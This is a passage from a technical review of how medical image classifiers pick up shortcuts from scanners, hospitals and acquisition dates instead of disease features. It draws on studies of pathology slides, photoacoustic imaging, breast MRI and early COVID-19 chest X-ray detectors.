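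The fifth model, UNI, showed no such grouping, but a classifier built on its features still gave inconsistent predictions of a cancer mutation across scanners. The standard deviation of its scores for the same specimen averaged 40% of their mean, and the five models ranged from 32% to 45%. These percentages are somewhat hard to interpret because the raw scores can be close to zero, which makes the ratio very large.

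The maps show that scanners affect the features, but they do not measure how accurately one could identify the scanner from those features. The effect still matters for developers who train only a small classifier on top of a foundation model, because the features they use can contain traces of the scanner even if they never handle the original pixels.

### Recovering the date

Schmitt, Maron and colleagues (2021) compared date, site and scanner in *Hidden Variables in Deep Learning Digital Pathology*. They used 427 melanoma slides from five German institutions, with one slide per patient. Because every slide showed melanoma, a network could not predict the year or hospital from the diagnosis.

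They trained a standard network, ResNet50, separately for each task. The network classified small tiles of a slide, and the average of its scores for the tiles decided the slide's class. The researchers repeated the training five times and deliberately kept it short, so that the networks would learn only prominent differences. The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy within each class:

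| Task | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Which of two scanners made the image | 100% |
| Which of four institutions prepared the slide | 97.9% |
| Whether the patient was 48 or younger, or over 78 | 87.5% |
| Kiel slides, 2015 or 2017 | 83.5% |
| Kiel slides, 2014 or 2016 | 82.0% |
| Heidelberg slides, 2016 or 2018 | 63.2% |
| Kiel slides, 2016 or 2018 | 56.7% |
| Heidelberg slides, 2015 or 2017 | 56.1% |

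The paper's abstract gives 100% as the result for slide origin, but in the full results that figure is for scanner type. To test scanner type, Schmitt and colleagues scanned the same 54 slides on two machines and matched the resolution, so neither tissue nor staining could explain the result. To test slide origin, they used one type of scanner for all four institutions, which points to differences in how laboratories prepared the slides.

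The dates record when the slides were prepared, not when they were scanned. In each comparison between years, all the slides came from one institution and one type of scanner. The networks therefore had to rely on whatever else differed between the years, such as staining, the patients or the age of the slides. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that slides change gradually as they age but can change suddenly when a new staining protocol is introduced.

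In the Kiel results, the network could distinguish 2014 from 2016 and 2015 from 2017, but barely distinguished 2016 from 2018. A single, sudden change in procedure around the end of 2015 would produce this pattern, since it would fall between the years in each of the first two pairs but before both years in the third. The study does not identify such a change, so this is only a possible explanation.

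The weakest results are close to chance. Some test sets may have had as few as ten slides per class, in which case classifying one more slide correctly would raise balanced accuracy by five percentage points. The confidence interval for the lowest result, 52.7% to 59.5%, comes from repeated training runs and doesn't measure how much the result would vary with different patients.

If the acquisition period leaves only a faint trace in an image, a model can gain less from it. In the invented dataset, a rule that always recognised the old scanner had an AUC of 0.85. If the rule identified the period with 83.5% accuracy instead, its AUC would fall to about 0.73, and at 56.1% accuracy to about 0.54, assuming errors were equally common in both periods and unrelated to disease.

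Date alone may therefore be a weak shortcut when a hospital keeps the same equipment and procedures. If the hospital replaced its scanner between the two periods, a network could identify the period from the scanner alone. The Schmitt study held scanner type constant when comparing years, so it probably understates how recognisable the period is in collections where date and scanner change together.

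Badgeley and colleagues tested whether the date of a hip X-ray could be predicted from the image alone, using their X-rays from 2008 to 2016. They shrank the images to 299 × 299 pixels, ran them through a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and condensed its output into ten numbers per image. A simple linear model used these numbers to predict the year in which a doctor ordered the scan, with an R² of 0.39. The model accounted for 39% of the variation in year, but its typical error was only about 22% smaller than that of always guessing the average year.

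The same ten numbers distinguished the two most common scanner models with an AUC of 1.00 and the two most common brands with an AUC of 0.98. The X-rays came from 12 devices, so the result for year may have come partly from recognising machines that the hospitals used in different years. A test within each device would show how well the numbers still distinguish acquisition dates.

The breast thermography dataset offers weaker evidence. *Evaluating Federated Vision-Language and Vision-Only Models for Privacy-Aware Breast Cancer Imaging* reports correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 between the models' disease scores and acquisition year. Framing and posture also differed between the periods, which would give a network visible cues to use. But the researchers did not train a network to predict the year, and because diagnosis and year were almost completely linked, the scores of any accurate disease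 model would correlate with year.

Even when a network predicts an image's date correctly, we can't tell from that alone which trace it used. Jöchl and Uhl re-examined a method that supposedly dated photographs from sensor defects and found that it relied on something else, most likely scene content. In medical images, a network could similarly rely on changes in the patients. Schmitt and colleagues' network could often distinguish young from old patients, so if the average age of a hospital's patients rose over the years, a network might be able to date its slides even if the laboratory never changed.

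### Rescanning and recutting old slides

Rescanning archived slides on the current machine, as a developer might do to remove scanner differences, does not restore the slides to their original condition. Shaker, Sardana and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy of whole slide image based image analysis*, studied bowel cancer slides from 2012 to 2014 that their laboratory had first scanned within a month of preparation. They later rescanned the stored slides on the same scanner model and measured the tumours with an algorithm trained on 20 recent images.

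Only 18 of 68 rescans (26%) gave a tumour area within 10% of the original. The total tissue area was similar in 56 (82%), so most of the disagreement was about which tissue the algorithm counted as tumour. Shaker and colleagues report that the rescans generally showed less tumour, and that the difference was larger for older slides.

Cutting fresh sections from the stored tissue blocks worked even less well. Only 3 of 31 recuts (10%) gave a tumour area within 10% of the original. Folds, wrinkles or ridges from cutting affected 45% of the sections, and 32% had holes where tissue had fallen out. A recut also comes from a different layer of the tumour, so the areas would differ somewhat even in a new block. The paper has conflicting statements about whether recuts showed more or less tumour area, so the direction of the error is unclear.

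These measurements do not test whether a network could recover a slide's age, and they cannot isolate the effect of fading. Isolating fading would require also rescanning recent slides, which have had no time to fade, to see how much the tumour area varies between two scans of the same slide. Shaker and colleagues report no such comparison. They recommend keeping the scans made when the tissue was fresh, which avoids fading but preserves any differences between the scanners of the time.

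## When a classifier uses the period instead of the disease

The third premise is that the trained model uses traces of the acquisition period. It may not use them even if they are visible. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) made a similar point about race and sex in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. A model may encode such information, but it is hard to show that the model uses it.

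In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 230,697 chest X-rays from one US hospital. They used six pretrained networks to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on those numbers to detect ten findings, such as edema. They then removed from the numbers whatever a linear model could predict from one patient attribute, retrained the classifier, and recorded how far its AUC fell.

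Sex was the easiest attribute to recover (AUC 0.94), but removing it lowered the AUC for the findings by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover (0.77), yet removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The strength of the link between attribute and finding explained about half of the variation in these drops, and ease of recovery predicted them much less well. Some of the reliance on heart failure is probably legitimate, because heart failure causes edema. The attributes described patients, not scanners or dates. The method also removes only linear traces of an attribute, so it can miss other ways a classifier uses it.

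Differences in equipment can also be easy for a network to detect but almost useless for predicting disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley et al., 2018) describes a network trained at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York to tell whether a portable X-ray came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. It was right on all 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates differed significantly, at 41.1% and 32.8%. But so few of the X-rays came from the emergency department that, by the reported counts, department alone would predict pneumonia with an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance.

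### Why training favours an easy cue

Using the scanner as a cue lowers the training loss in the invented dataset, so a successfully trained network should rely on it somewhat. But networks often rely on such cues more than the statistics justify.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated data with two features, a real one that indicated the correct label 90% of the time and a shortcut. In one setting, the shortcut was right only 85% of the time, but they scaled it up to be 64 times as large.

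Networks relied on that shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more. Linear models showed little of this bias. In a version with pictures, a standard network relied too heavily on the colour of the larger of two shapes, even when the smaller shape's colour was more predictive. A scanner's contrast or noise affects the whole image, while an early tumour covers very little of it, so networks may well favour scanner traces in the same way.

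A perfectly correlated cue can also be harmless. For *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023), the researchers stacked pairs of small pictures and trained networks on the result. Both pictures indicated the label perfectly during training, and then the researchers blanked out the top one for testing. The bottom picture showed a coat or a dress:

- When the top picture was a photograph of an aeroplane or a car, which is harder to classify than clothing, accuracy on the bottom picture alone was 98.95%.
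- When the top picture was a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easier, accuracy fell to 50.75%, about chance.

Before the blanking, both networks scored above 99% on held-out pairs, so an ordinary test would not have told them apart. The comparison suggests that an easily recognised scanner is most dangerous when the disease is subtle. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) had reported a more extreme result on synthetic data, where networks relied exclusively on the simplest feature even when every complex feature was more predictive.

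This happens partly because of how models are trained. With logarithmic loss, the strength of the correction from each image is one minus the probability the model assigns to the right answer, so an image classified correctly with 98% confidence contributes only 0.02. Once the model can use an easy cue to classify most images correctly and with high confidence, little correction remains to drive further learning.

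LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a shortcut can stop a small network from learning the real pattern. In their artificial task, the label depends on two inputs together, and neither is informative alone. A third input agrees with the label in nearly every example. The network learns this third input first, at an exponential rate, and its growing confidence then suppresses learning of the real pattern. Accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the third input agrees with the label and 0% on examples where it doesn't, even with enough data to learn the real pattern if the shortcut were absent.

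The proof applies when the link is so strong that the share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows, which is close to complete confounding. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when this share stays fixed, the network eventually learns the real pattern too, without forgetting the shortcut.

### Too few exceptions, and easy to memorise

The invented dataset has a fixed share of exceptions, so a model that used only the scanner would still have plenty left to learn. But only 100 of the 10,000 images show the rare class on the new scanner. Networks usually train on small random batches, and about 72% of 32-image batches would contain none of these 100 images.

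A large network can also fit those 100 images without learning what the disease looks like. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can happen in a simulation where a strong shortcut matched the label in 90% of training examples, while a weaker, real feature was available in all of them.

In the first version, the examples had no individual noise. The model learned the shortcut, then switched to the real feature because nothing else could explain the exceptions to the shortcut, and it did well on new data. In the second version, each example had its own random noise. The model used that noise to memorise the exceptions and reached zero training loss without needing the real feature. For a linear model, Bayat and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including a strong shortcut and plenty of individual noise, predictions on new examples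 end up following the shortcut entirely. Medical images contain plenty of individual detail, such as the shape of a patient's ribs or the position of a cable.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found a similar pattern in photographs of celebrities. The task was to recognise blond hair, which was linked to gender, and blond men were the smallest group. As the researchers widened the network, its average error fell, but its error on the worst group rose from 25.6% to over 60%. In a simulation with 3,000 examples, larger models raised worst-group error more when the shortcut matched the label in more of the examples and when the shortcut was less noisy than the real feature. When the groups were equal in size, larger models lowered that error.

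*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to a small set of neurons. These neurons strongly affect accuracy on the exceptions during training but have little effect on accuracy for the other examples.

*The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021), however, reports that under ordinary training, increasing a network's size never hurt performance on the worst group and sometimes helped, especially with pretrained models. This is compatible with the results of Sagawa and colleagues, because the harm they measured arose when training gave extra weight to the small groups. Without that weighting, their models did poorly on the worst group at every size.

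The shortage of exceptions is therefore a better-supported explanation than network size. All this evidence comes from simulations and everyday datasets. The small groups in these experiments are small because they break the link, not because one class is rare. A rare disease makes such a group even smaller, but the experiments did not isolate the effect of rarity.

### Strengthening the link step by step

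If a classifier relies on the scanner, strengthening the link between scanner and label in its training data should make it rely on the scanner more. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026), by Bender, Knopp and colleagues, tests this. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the ultrasound that tissue emits as it absorbs the light. The researchers examined four devices of the same commercial model. They measured three in a water bath and used images from two, devices 1 and 2, for the experiments on people.

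Those images showed the calves of 295 people, about half of them healthy and half with peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries of the legs. The images came from two artery-disease studies according to the abstract, but three according to the methods section. By the reported counts, the natural correlation between device and disease was only about 0.05, so the researchers created stronger correlations by choosing which people to include.

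The researchers first tried to remove the device differences. They repaired the signals of faulty sensors, reduced electrical noise, averaged repeated frames and aligned the depth of the skin. They then scored how closely the similarity between pairs of images matched whether each pair shared a device, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. The corrections lowered this score from 0.440 to 0.189, while the same score for health status stayed near 0.04. They had therefore removed much of the device signal and little of the disease signal, but image similarity was still more closely related to device than to health status.

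A network could still identify the device from the corrected images with an AUC of 1.0. Even on patches of 3 by 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, it reached 0.98 with all the wavelengths and 0.74 with only one. Recognising the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

For the main experiment, the researchers trained disease classifiers at nine values of phi, from −1 to 1. Each training set had 96 people, with 48 in each class and 48 on each device, so only the pairing of class and device varied. At a phi of −0.5, for example, 36 of the 48 patients came from device 2 and 12 from device 1. At each value of phi, the researchers averaged the scores of five models, which they tested on 64 other people, 16 from each combination of class and device. They could then reweight these four groups to calculate performance for any value of phi in the test data.

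The classifier trained at −0.5 did well only when the test data had an equally strong or stronger link in the same direction. Its AUC dropped steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. The AUC of the classifier trained at 0 was stable throughout.

| Difference between the two devices | Trained at phi −0.5 | Trained at phi 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Sensitivity | 0.31 | 0.13 |

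For the gaps in the first column, the paper's formulas imply that balanced accuracy would fall by about 10 percentage points if the link disappeared and by about 20 if it reversed at the same strength. These estimates are rough because each cell has 16 people, so one person changes a sensitivity or specificity by six points. The interval for the 0.31 gap just reaches zero, and the data cannot rule out a sizeable gap in the classifier trained without a link. The paper also contradicts itself on the direction of the bias. Its definition of phi implies too many positive calls on device 2, but a caption names device 1.

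The overall pattern is more convincing than any single gap. Bias was already evident at a phi of 0.25, where 30 of the 48 patients were imaged with one device, and it grew as the link strengthened. At a phi of 1 or −1, the classifiers' outputs depended on the device alone. Heat maps showed that the image regions influencing the scores shifted from the middle of the tissue to areas above the skin, where there are device traces but no tissue to diagnose. A second type of network, a transformer, gave similar results.

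The classifier trained at 0 still carried information about the device in its early layers, but this had no clear effect on its decisions. The information was equally easy to detect in every version of the experiment, and it did harm only when the training data made it useful. One limitation is that the two devices were slightly different versions of the same model, so two machines of the same version might differ less.

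Zech and colleagues had run a similar experiment in 2018 with a rarer diagnosis. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of pneumonia cases from each hospital varied. They trained a network on each group and tested it on new images from the same two hospitals and on X-rays from Indiana.

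| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

A stronger link raised the score at the hospitals that supplied the training data, while the Indiana score fell. The fall is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The gap between the two columns is clearer and was statistically significant in all four unbalanced groups.

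As in the invented dataset, class imbalance kept the phi coefficient low, even in the most extreme groups. With 990 of 1,000 pneumonia cases from one hospital, it works out to only 0.22, which is below the weakest association that Bender and colleagues tested. Yet the AUC at the training hospitals was up to 0.16 too high compared with the balanced group.

### Equally complete links, different cues

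Bender and colleagues kept the cue the same and varied how it was linked to the label. *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) varied the cue instead, using breast MRI from Duke University. Everyone in that collection had breast cancer, so the task was to decide whether a single slice of a scan contained a tumour. Each experiment tied the label completely to one attribute. In the scanner version, every tumour slice in the training and validation data came from a machine with a 1.5-tesla magnet, and every tumour-free slice from a 3-tesla one. There was no such link among the test patients.

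| Attribute tied to the label | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (600 training patients) | 0.76 and 0.79 | 0.82 for the first network |
| Magnetic field strength | 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Ethnicity | 0.85 and 0.81 | 0.72 and 0.71 |
| Menopausal status | 0.85 and 0.71 | 0.71 and 0.69 |
| Planned type of surgery | 0.70 and 0.75 | 0.74 and 0.77 |

The paired figures are for a convolutional network and a transformer. With field strength tied to the label, both networks classified every 1.5-tesla image as showing a tumour and every 3-tesla image as tumour-free. In ten repetitions with different patients, validation accuracy reached nearly 100% within the first few passes through the training data, while test accuracy stayed near 50%. Won and colleagues report that people cannot tell the two kinds of image apart by eye, so a visual check would not have revealed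 the problem.

The other attributes were tied to the label just as completely but reduced test accuracy far less. The networks apparently could not use surgery type, since test accuracy was slightly higher than validation accuracy. The experiments had different numbers of patients, so small differences between rows mean little, but the drop for field strength is too large for sample size to explain. The results support the view that a model's reliance on a cue depends on both how easily the model can recognise the cue and how strongly the cue predicts the label.

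### Links that researchers did not create

Experiments on deliberately constructed datasets show that a model can use the scanner, but not that models trained on ordinary hospital data do so. Zech and colleagues also trained a network on the two hospitals' X-rays with their natural pneumonia rates, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on the combined test images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. Much of its apparent performance on the combined images came from giving higher scores to Mount Sinai's patients.

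In Indiana its AUC was 0.815, well below the internal 0.931 but above the 0.725 and 0.756 of networks trained at a single hospital. All three Indiana figures are uncertain because there were few cases. Combining the hospitals therefore made the internal result misleading, but it did not necessarily make the network worse elsewhere. The hospitals also labelled their images differently. The software that extracted Mount Sinai's diagnoses from written reports counted possible pneumonia more liberally, which probably explains part of the gap in rates.

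In the hip fracture data of Badgeley and colleagues, fractures were rare, and their link to hospital variables such as the scanner arose in routine care. The network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78 on a random test set. The AUC fell to 0.67 when the test set was balanced for patient characteristics such as age, and to 0.52 when it was also balanced for hospital variables, including the scanner. The network had apparently learned very little about fractures. Because many variables were balanced at once, it is unclear how much of the drop came from the scanner and how much from other variables, such as the department or the priority of the order.

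### Missed disease or false alarms

Using the period does harm only if the fifth premise also holds, and the link between period and disease weakens or disappears in use. After a hospital replaces its only scanner, the link disappears because sick and healthy patients are all scanned on the new machine. In the invented dataset, the rule that flags old-scanner images would then flag nobody. Its sensitivity would fall from 80% to zero, and its AUC would fall from 0.85 to 0.5 because every patient would get the same score. If 5% of patients had the disease, its accuracy would rise from 89.5% to 95%, so a hospital that monitored only accuracy would see an improvement.

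A clinic that still used the old scanner would have the opposite problem, with an alarm for every patient.

Real models usually combine a shortcut with some knowledge of the disease. Suppose the image also shows a genuine sign, present in 50% of rare-class images and 10% of common-class images on either scanner. A model that combined it with the scanner in the way that best fits the training data would give these probabilities of the rare disease:

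- old scanner, sign present: 68%
- old scanner, sign absent: 19%
- new scanner, sign present: 5.5%
- new scanner, sign absent: 0.6%

If the hospital flags every patient above 10%, it will flag the same patients with this model as with the scanner rule. The sign changes how patients are ranked but never moves anyone across the threshold.

| Where the model is used | Rare cases flagged | Common cases flagged | AUC, scanner only | AUC, scanner and sign |
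|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | 80% | 10% | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| New scanner only | 0% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Old scanner only | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Half on each, no link to disease | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

A model that used only the sign would have an AUC of 0.70 in every row, and would flag 50% of rare cases and 10% of common ones. On the new scanner alone, the combined model ranks patients equally well but misses every case. Lowering the threshold to 5% would fix this. No single threshold can fix the errors at the clinic with both scanners, because the combined model's use of the scanner ranks healthy patients on the old machine above sick patients on the new one.

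The errors reverse when the rare class comes mainly from the newer machine, as in the US mammography data of Tsue and colleagues. A model that relied on that link would raise too many false alarms after the older machine was retired. The direction of the errors is hard to predict on a third machine that was absent from the training data, because the model might treat its images like those from either of the other two.

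A model that relies on a confounder can be of little use even when the confounder is also linked to the disease in the clinic. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which shows up on later X-rays. Murali and colleagues trained a network to detect collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.94 when the affected patients had a drain and 0.74 when they did not, with the same healthy patients for comparison. The two groups of affected patients may differ in other ways, so the drain may not explain the whole gap. But the network did worse on patients who might still need a diagnosis than on those whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

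### From scanners and hospitals to dates

None of these medical experiments varied the acquisition date alone. Bender and colleagues varied the device, Won and colleagues the magnetic field strength, and Zech and colleagues the hospital. The Mount Sinai X-rays dated from 2009 to 2016 and the NIH ones from 1992 to 2015, so part of the difference between the hospitals may be due to the period, but Zech and colleagues did not separate the effect of period from that of hospital.

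The results should carry over well when a change of period means a change of machine, because switching from a 1.5-tesla to a 3-tesla scanner changes the images in the same way whether the scanners are in different rooms or used in different years. They carry over less well to years with the same equipment and procedures. In the melanoma slides that Schmitt and colleagues studied, years were much harder to recognise than scanners. Bender and colleagues expect a given link between a confounder and a disease to do less harm when the confounder leaves a fainter trace in the images or the disease is easier to recognise, so a classifier is probably less likely to rely on gradual changes within one machine than on a change of machine.

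The ageing of a single device could still matter in a study that recruits one group after the other. Bender and colleagues warn that it can become linked to the diagnosis if researchers image healthy volunteers in the first year and patients in the second.

Confounding by time also differs from confounding by place because a model trained on two past periods will mostly receive images from a later one, while a model trained at two hospitals may continue to receive images from both. If the rare class, disease, came mainly from the earlier training period and new images look more like those from the later period, the model will probably miss disease.

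## COVID-19 radiographs: patients from 2020 and controls from earlier years

For the first COVID-19 detectors, the main risk of confounding by acquisition time was false alarms. Scientists discovered the virus in December 2019, so every image of the disease was recent, while many developers took their controls from chest X-ray collections made between 1992 and 2017. A model could learn to label recent images as COVID-19 and then raise false alarms in a hospital in 2020, where every patient's image was recent.

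In these datasets, diagnosis was almost completely confounded with acquisition period. It also correlated with the hospital, the file format and how curators had gathered the images. Most studies of the detectors measured the combined effect of these differences between sources, and none isolated the effect of the date.

### Where the images came from

*On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues, 2020) traced the public collections as they stood in August 2020. Many developers got their COVID-19 images from a repository by Joseph Paul Cohen and colleagues, who had copied X-rays from online publications, websites and PDF files. About 450 of the repository's 650 images showed COVID-19 and only 20 had no finding, so developers who wanted healthy controls had to get them from other sources.

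The controls in COVIDx, a dataset for training a detector called COVID-Net, came from a subset of ChestX-ray14, whose images date from 1992 to 2015. Two other compilations used controls from a children's hospital in Guangzhou. Those children were one to five years old, while the youngest patient in Cohen's repository was 20, so a network could separate the classes by ribcage size.

COVIDx may also contain duplicate patients because images were copied between collections. Two of its entries have nearly identical case notes, and both describe a 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1 °C. If he is the same patient, a random split could put his images in both the training set and the test set.

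### Recognising a collection with the lungs blacked out

Maguolo and Nanni (2020) gave an early warning in April 2020, in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*. They shrank each X-ray until its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the centre with a black square 300 pixels wide, which hid most of the lungs. They trained AlexNet, a fairly small convolutional network, to recognise which of four collections an image came from. One was Cohen's repository and the other three supplied controls.

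The network distinguished Cohen's images from those of each control collection with an AUC between 0.93 and 0.99, and the control collections from one another with an AUC of 0.999. A COVID-19 detector trained on such a mixture could therefore score very well without any information from the lungs.

In a second experiment, they trained networks to separate Cohen's images from two of the control collections, then tested the networks against the third. The AUC was 0.68 or 0.62 when the third collection came from adults, and about 0.4 when it came from the Guangzhou children. The networks labelled nearly every test image as COVID-19. They had apparently learned what the two control collections used in training looked like and treated everything else as COVID-19.

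Maguolo and Nanni also compared published results. Narin and colleagues reported 98% accuracy with 50 images from Cohen's repository and 50 healthy controls from the children's collection. Castiglioni and colleagues, who collected their own images of both classes, reported an AUC of 0.80.

### Half the performance disappears at new hospitals

The best-known study of these detectors is by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021. They built two datasets:

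- Dataset I copied common practice. It had 408 COVID-19 images from Cohen's repository and 112,120 controls from ChestX-ray14, or about 275 controls for every positive image.
- Dataset II was meant to be fairer. Its 1,596 positive images and 96,270 controls all came from the Valencia region of Spain, and the same research team had published both collections.

In Dataset II, the controls came from PadChest and were taken at a single hospital between 2009 and 2017, while the positives were taken at 11 hospitals between February and April 2020. Diagnosis was therefore still confounded with acquisition period, even though both groups came from the same region.

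Networks trained on Dataset I did very well on held-out images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on Dataset II. If performance means the AUC's distance above chance, halving it would lower a nearly perfect AUC to about 0.75. Networks trained on Dataset II also did well on held-out images from their own sources and poorly on Dataset I, which DeGrave and colleagues had not expected.

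Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, found similar results when the controls were pneumonia patients from before the pandemic. They cropped the images to the lungs. A network trained on COVID-19 images from Hannover and pneumonia images from ChestX-ray14 had an AUC of 1.00 on new images from those sources and 0.38 on images from other sources. For a network trained on the two Valencia collections, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.63. The AUC of 1.00 is based on only 30 test images, but the Valencia result is based on 97, and the AUC fell by a large amount in both cases.

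Ben Ahmed and colleagues compare the problem to telling a radiologist the year of each X-ray. The radiologist would find it easier to sort the images into before and after 2020 than to read them. Their experiment didn't test whether the networks recognised the year, because the hospitals and patients also differed.

A drop in performance on new data can have other causes, and DeGrave and colleagues checked several. Simpler models had the same gap. The datasets also defined positive cases differently, because Cohen's images came largely from publications, which tend to show visible disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests. The gap remained when they counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

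### What the networks looked at

DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's score. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the image's edges, the diaphragm and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of those letters differed between the collections.

They also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive, and vice versa. It made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed the side markers and changed the brightness of the borders. Both real signs of disease and shortcuts therefore distinguished the classes.

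The researchers edited some images directly, because highlighting a marker doesn't prove that it affects the prediction. In one pair, swapping the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray raised the negative image's score by 13.85 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of another image multiplied the predicted odds by about 700. These effects on individual images don't measure how much markers or posture contributed to the overall AUC.

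### A shortcut that passes an external test

Testing at another hospital exposes a shortcut only if its link with the diagnosis is weaker there. Very sick patients often can't stand for the usual X-ray, in which the beam enters through the back, so staff send it through the front instead. In two collections, Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found that signs of COVID-19 were more common in some of these frontal-beam views. A network that learned to recognise the beam's direction could therefore still do fairly well at a new hospital without recognising the disease.

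DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect the direction of the X-ray beam and the patient's sex in images from hospitals not included in their training data. Patient positioning also differed between positives and controls in a similar way in both datasets. The researchers concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance, since half of it disappeared on external data and shortcuts could explain part of the rest.

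That estimate is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the external score came from posture, sex or beam direction. That would have required external images in which those attributes were equally common in both classes. The result is better evidence that an external test can miss a shortcut than of how much real disease the models detected.

### Strict and loose selection rules

In *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022) compared two ways of choosing images. Their strict collection took both classes from 11 medical centres in Valencia between 26 February and 18 April 2020, and included only X-rays taken on the same day as a laboratory test. The loose collection was a version of COVIDx, with old controls from one source and positives from five others.

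They evaluated five networks but used COVID-Net as its developers had trained it on COVIDx, so the strict training rows below cover only the other four. Precision is the share of positive calls that are correct, and recall means sensitivity. Each test set had 300 positive and 300 negative images, so calling every image positive would give a precision of 0.50.

| Training collection | Test collection | Precision | Recall |
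|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | Loose | 0.96–0.99 | 0.77–0.87 |
| Loose | Strict | 0.55–0.61 | 0.41–0.55 |
| Strict | Strict | 0.65–0.76 | 0.59–0.71 |
| Strict | Loose | 0.58–0.82 | 0.57–0.72 |

The networks trained on the strict collection had much lower internal scores, but their scores changed far less when they were tested on the other collection. Shortcuts don't explain all of the difference between the internal scores. Dhont and colleagues point out that the strict collection probably includes mild infections that leave no visible signs on an X-ray, which would make its task harder for any model.

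In their most revealing experiment, they trained four networks with positives from Valencia and controls from COVIDx, then tested them on positives from COVIDx and controls from Valencia. The reported precision and recall imply that the networks classified roughly 95% or more of Valencia's uninfected patients as having COVID-19. When trained instead with positives from COVIDx and controls from Valencia, the networks detected only 4% to 8% of Valencia's infected patients.

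In both cases, the networks gave Valencia images the label that Valencia images had in training. They labeled COVIDx images less consistently, perhaps because those images came from several sources and had no single appearance for the networks to learn.

Setting every pixel outside the lungs to zero did not solve the problem. Networks trained on the loose collection still had internal precision of at least 0.95, but their precision fell to between 0.61 and 0.63 on the strict one. Dhont and colleagues attribute the bias to overall brightness, contrast and noise rather than to text or symbols. The experiment shows that the networks didn't need text to separate the sources, but they may have used it when it was there.

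The saliency maps rarely focused on areas inside the lungs, even for networks trained on the strict collection, which used patients from the same weeks.

### Controls from the same machines

Goldstein, Keidar and colleagues (2020), in *COVID-19 Classification of X-ray Images Using Deep Neural Networks*, used matched equipment to try to prevent confounding. They collected images of COVID-19 patients from portable X-ray machines at four Israeli hospitals. For controls, they used images taken on the same machines before December 2019, typically of patients with another respiratory disease. On 350 test images, their network had an AUC of 0.95, with 87.1% sensitivity and 92.4% specificity.

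This design is much better than taking controls from another country. It removes any difference between the classes in the use of portable and fixed machines, and a network can no longer separate the classes by recognising a machine that took images of only one class. Choosing controls with other lung diseases also makes the task more like a doctor's.

However, the same machines may have supplied different shares of the two classes. If one hospital had provided 60% of the positive images and 30% of the controls, a classifier that only recognised that hospital would have an AUC of 0.65. The paper describes the patients by age and sex, but its summary table has no breakdown by hospital or machine.

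More importantly, diagnosis and period remain completely confounded, because every control came before the pandemic and every COVID-19 patient after it began. Several things could have changed on the same machines:

- **Patient mix.** The 360 COVID-19 patients supplied 1,191 images, or about 3.3 each, while the 1,024 controls supplied 1,135, or about 1.1 each. Patients with repeated X-rays may have had longer stays and more tubes and cables. Where the paper records sex, 60% of the COVID-19 patients were men, compared with 52% of the controls.
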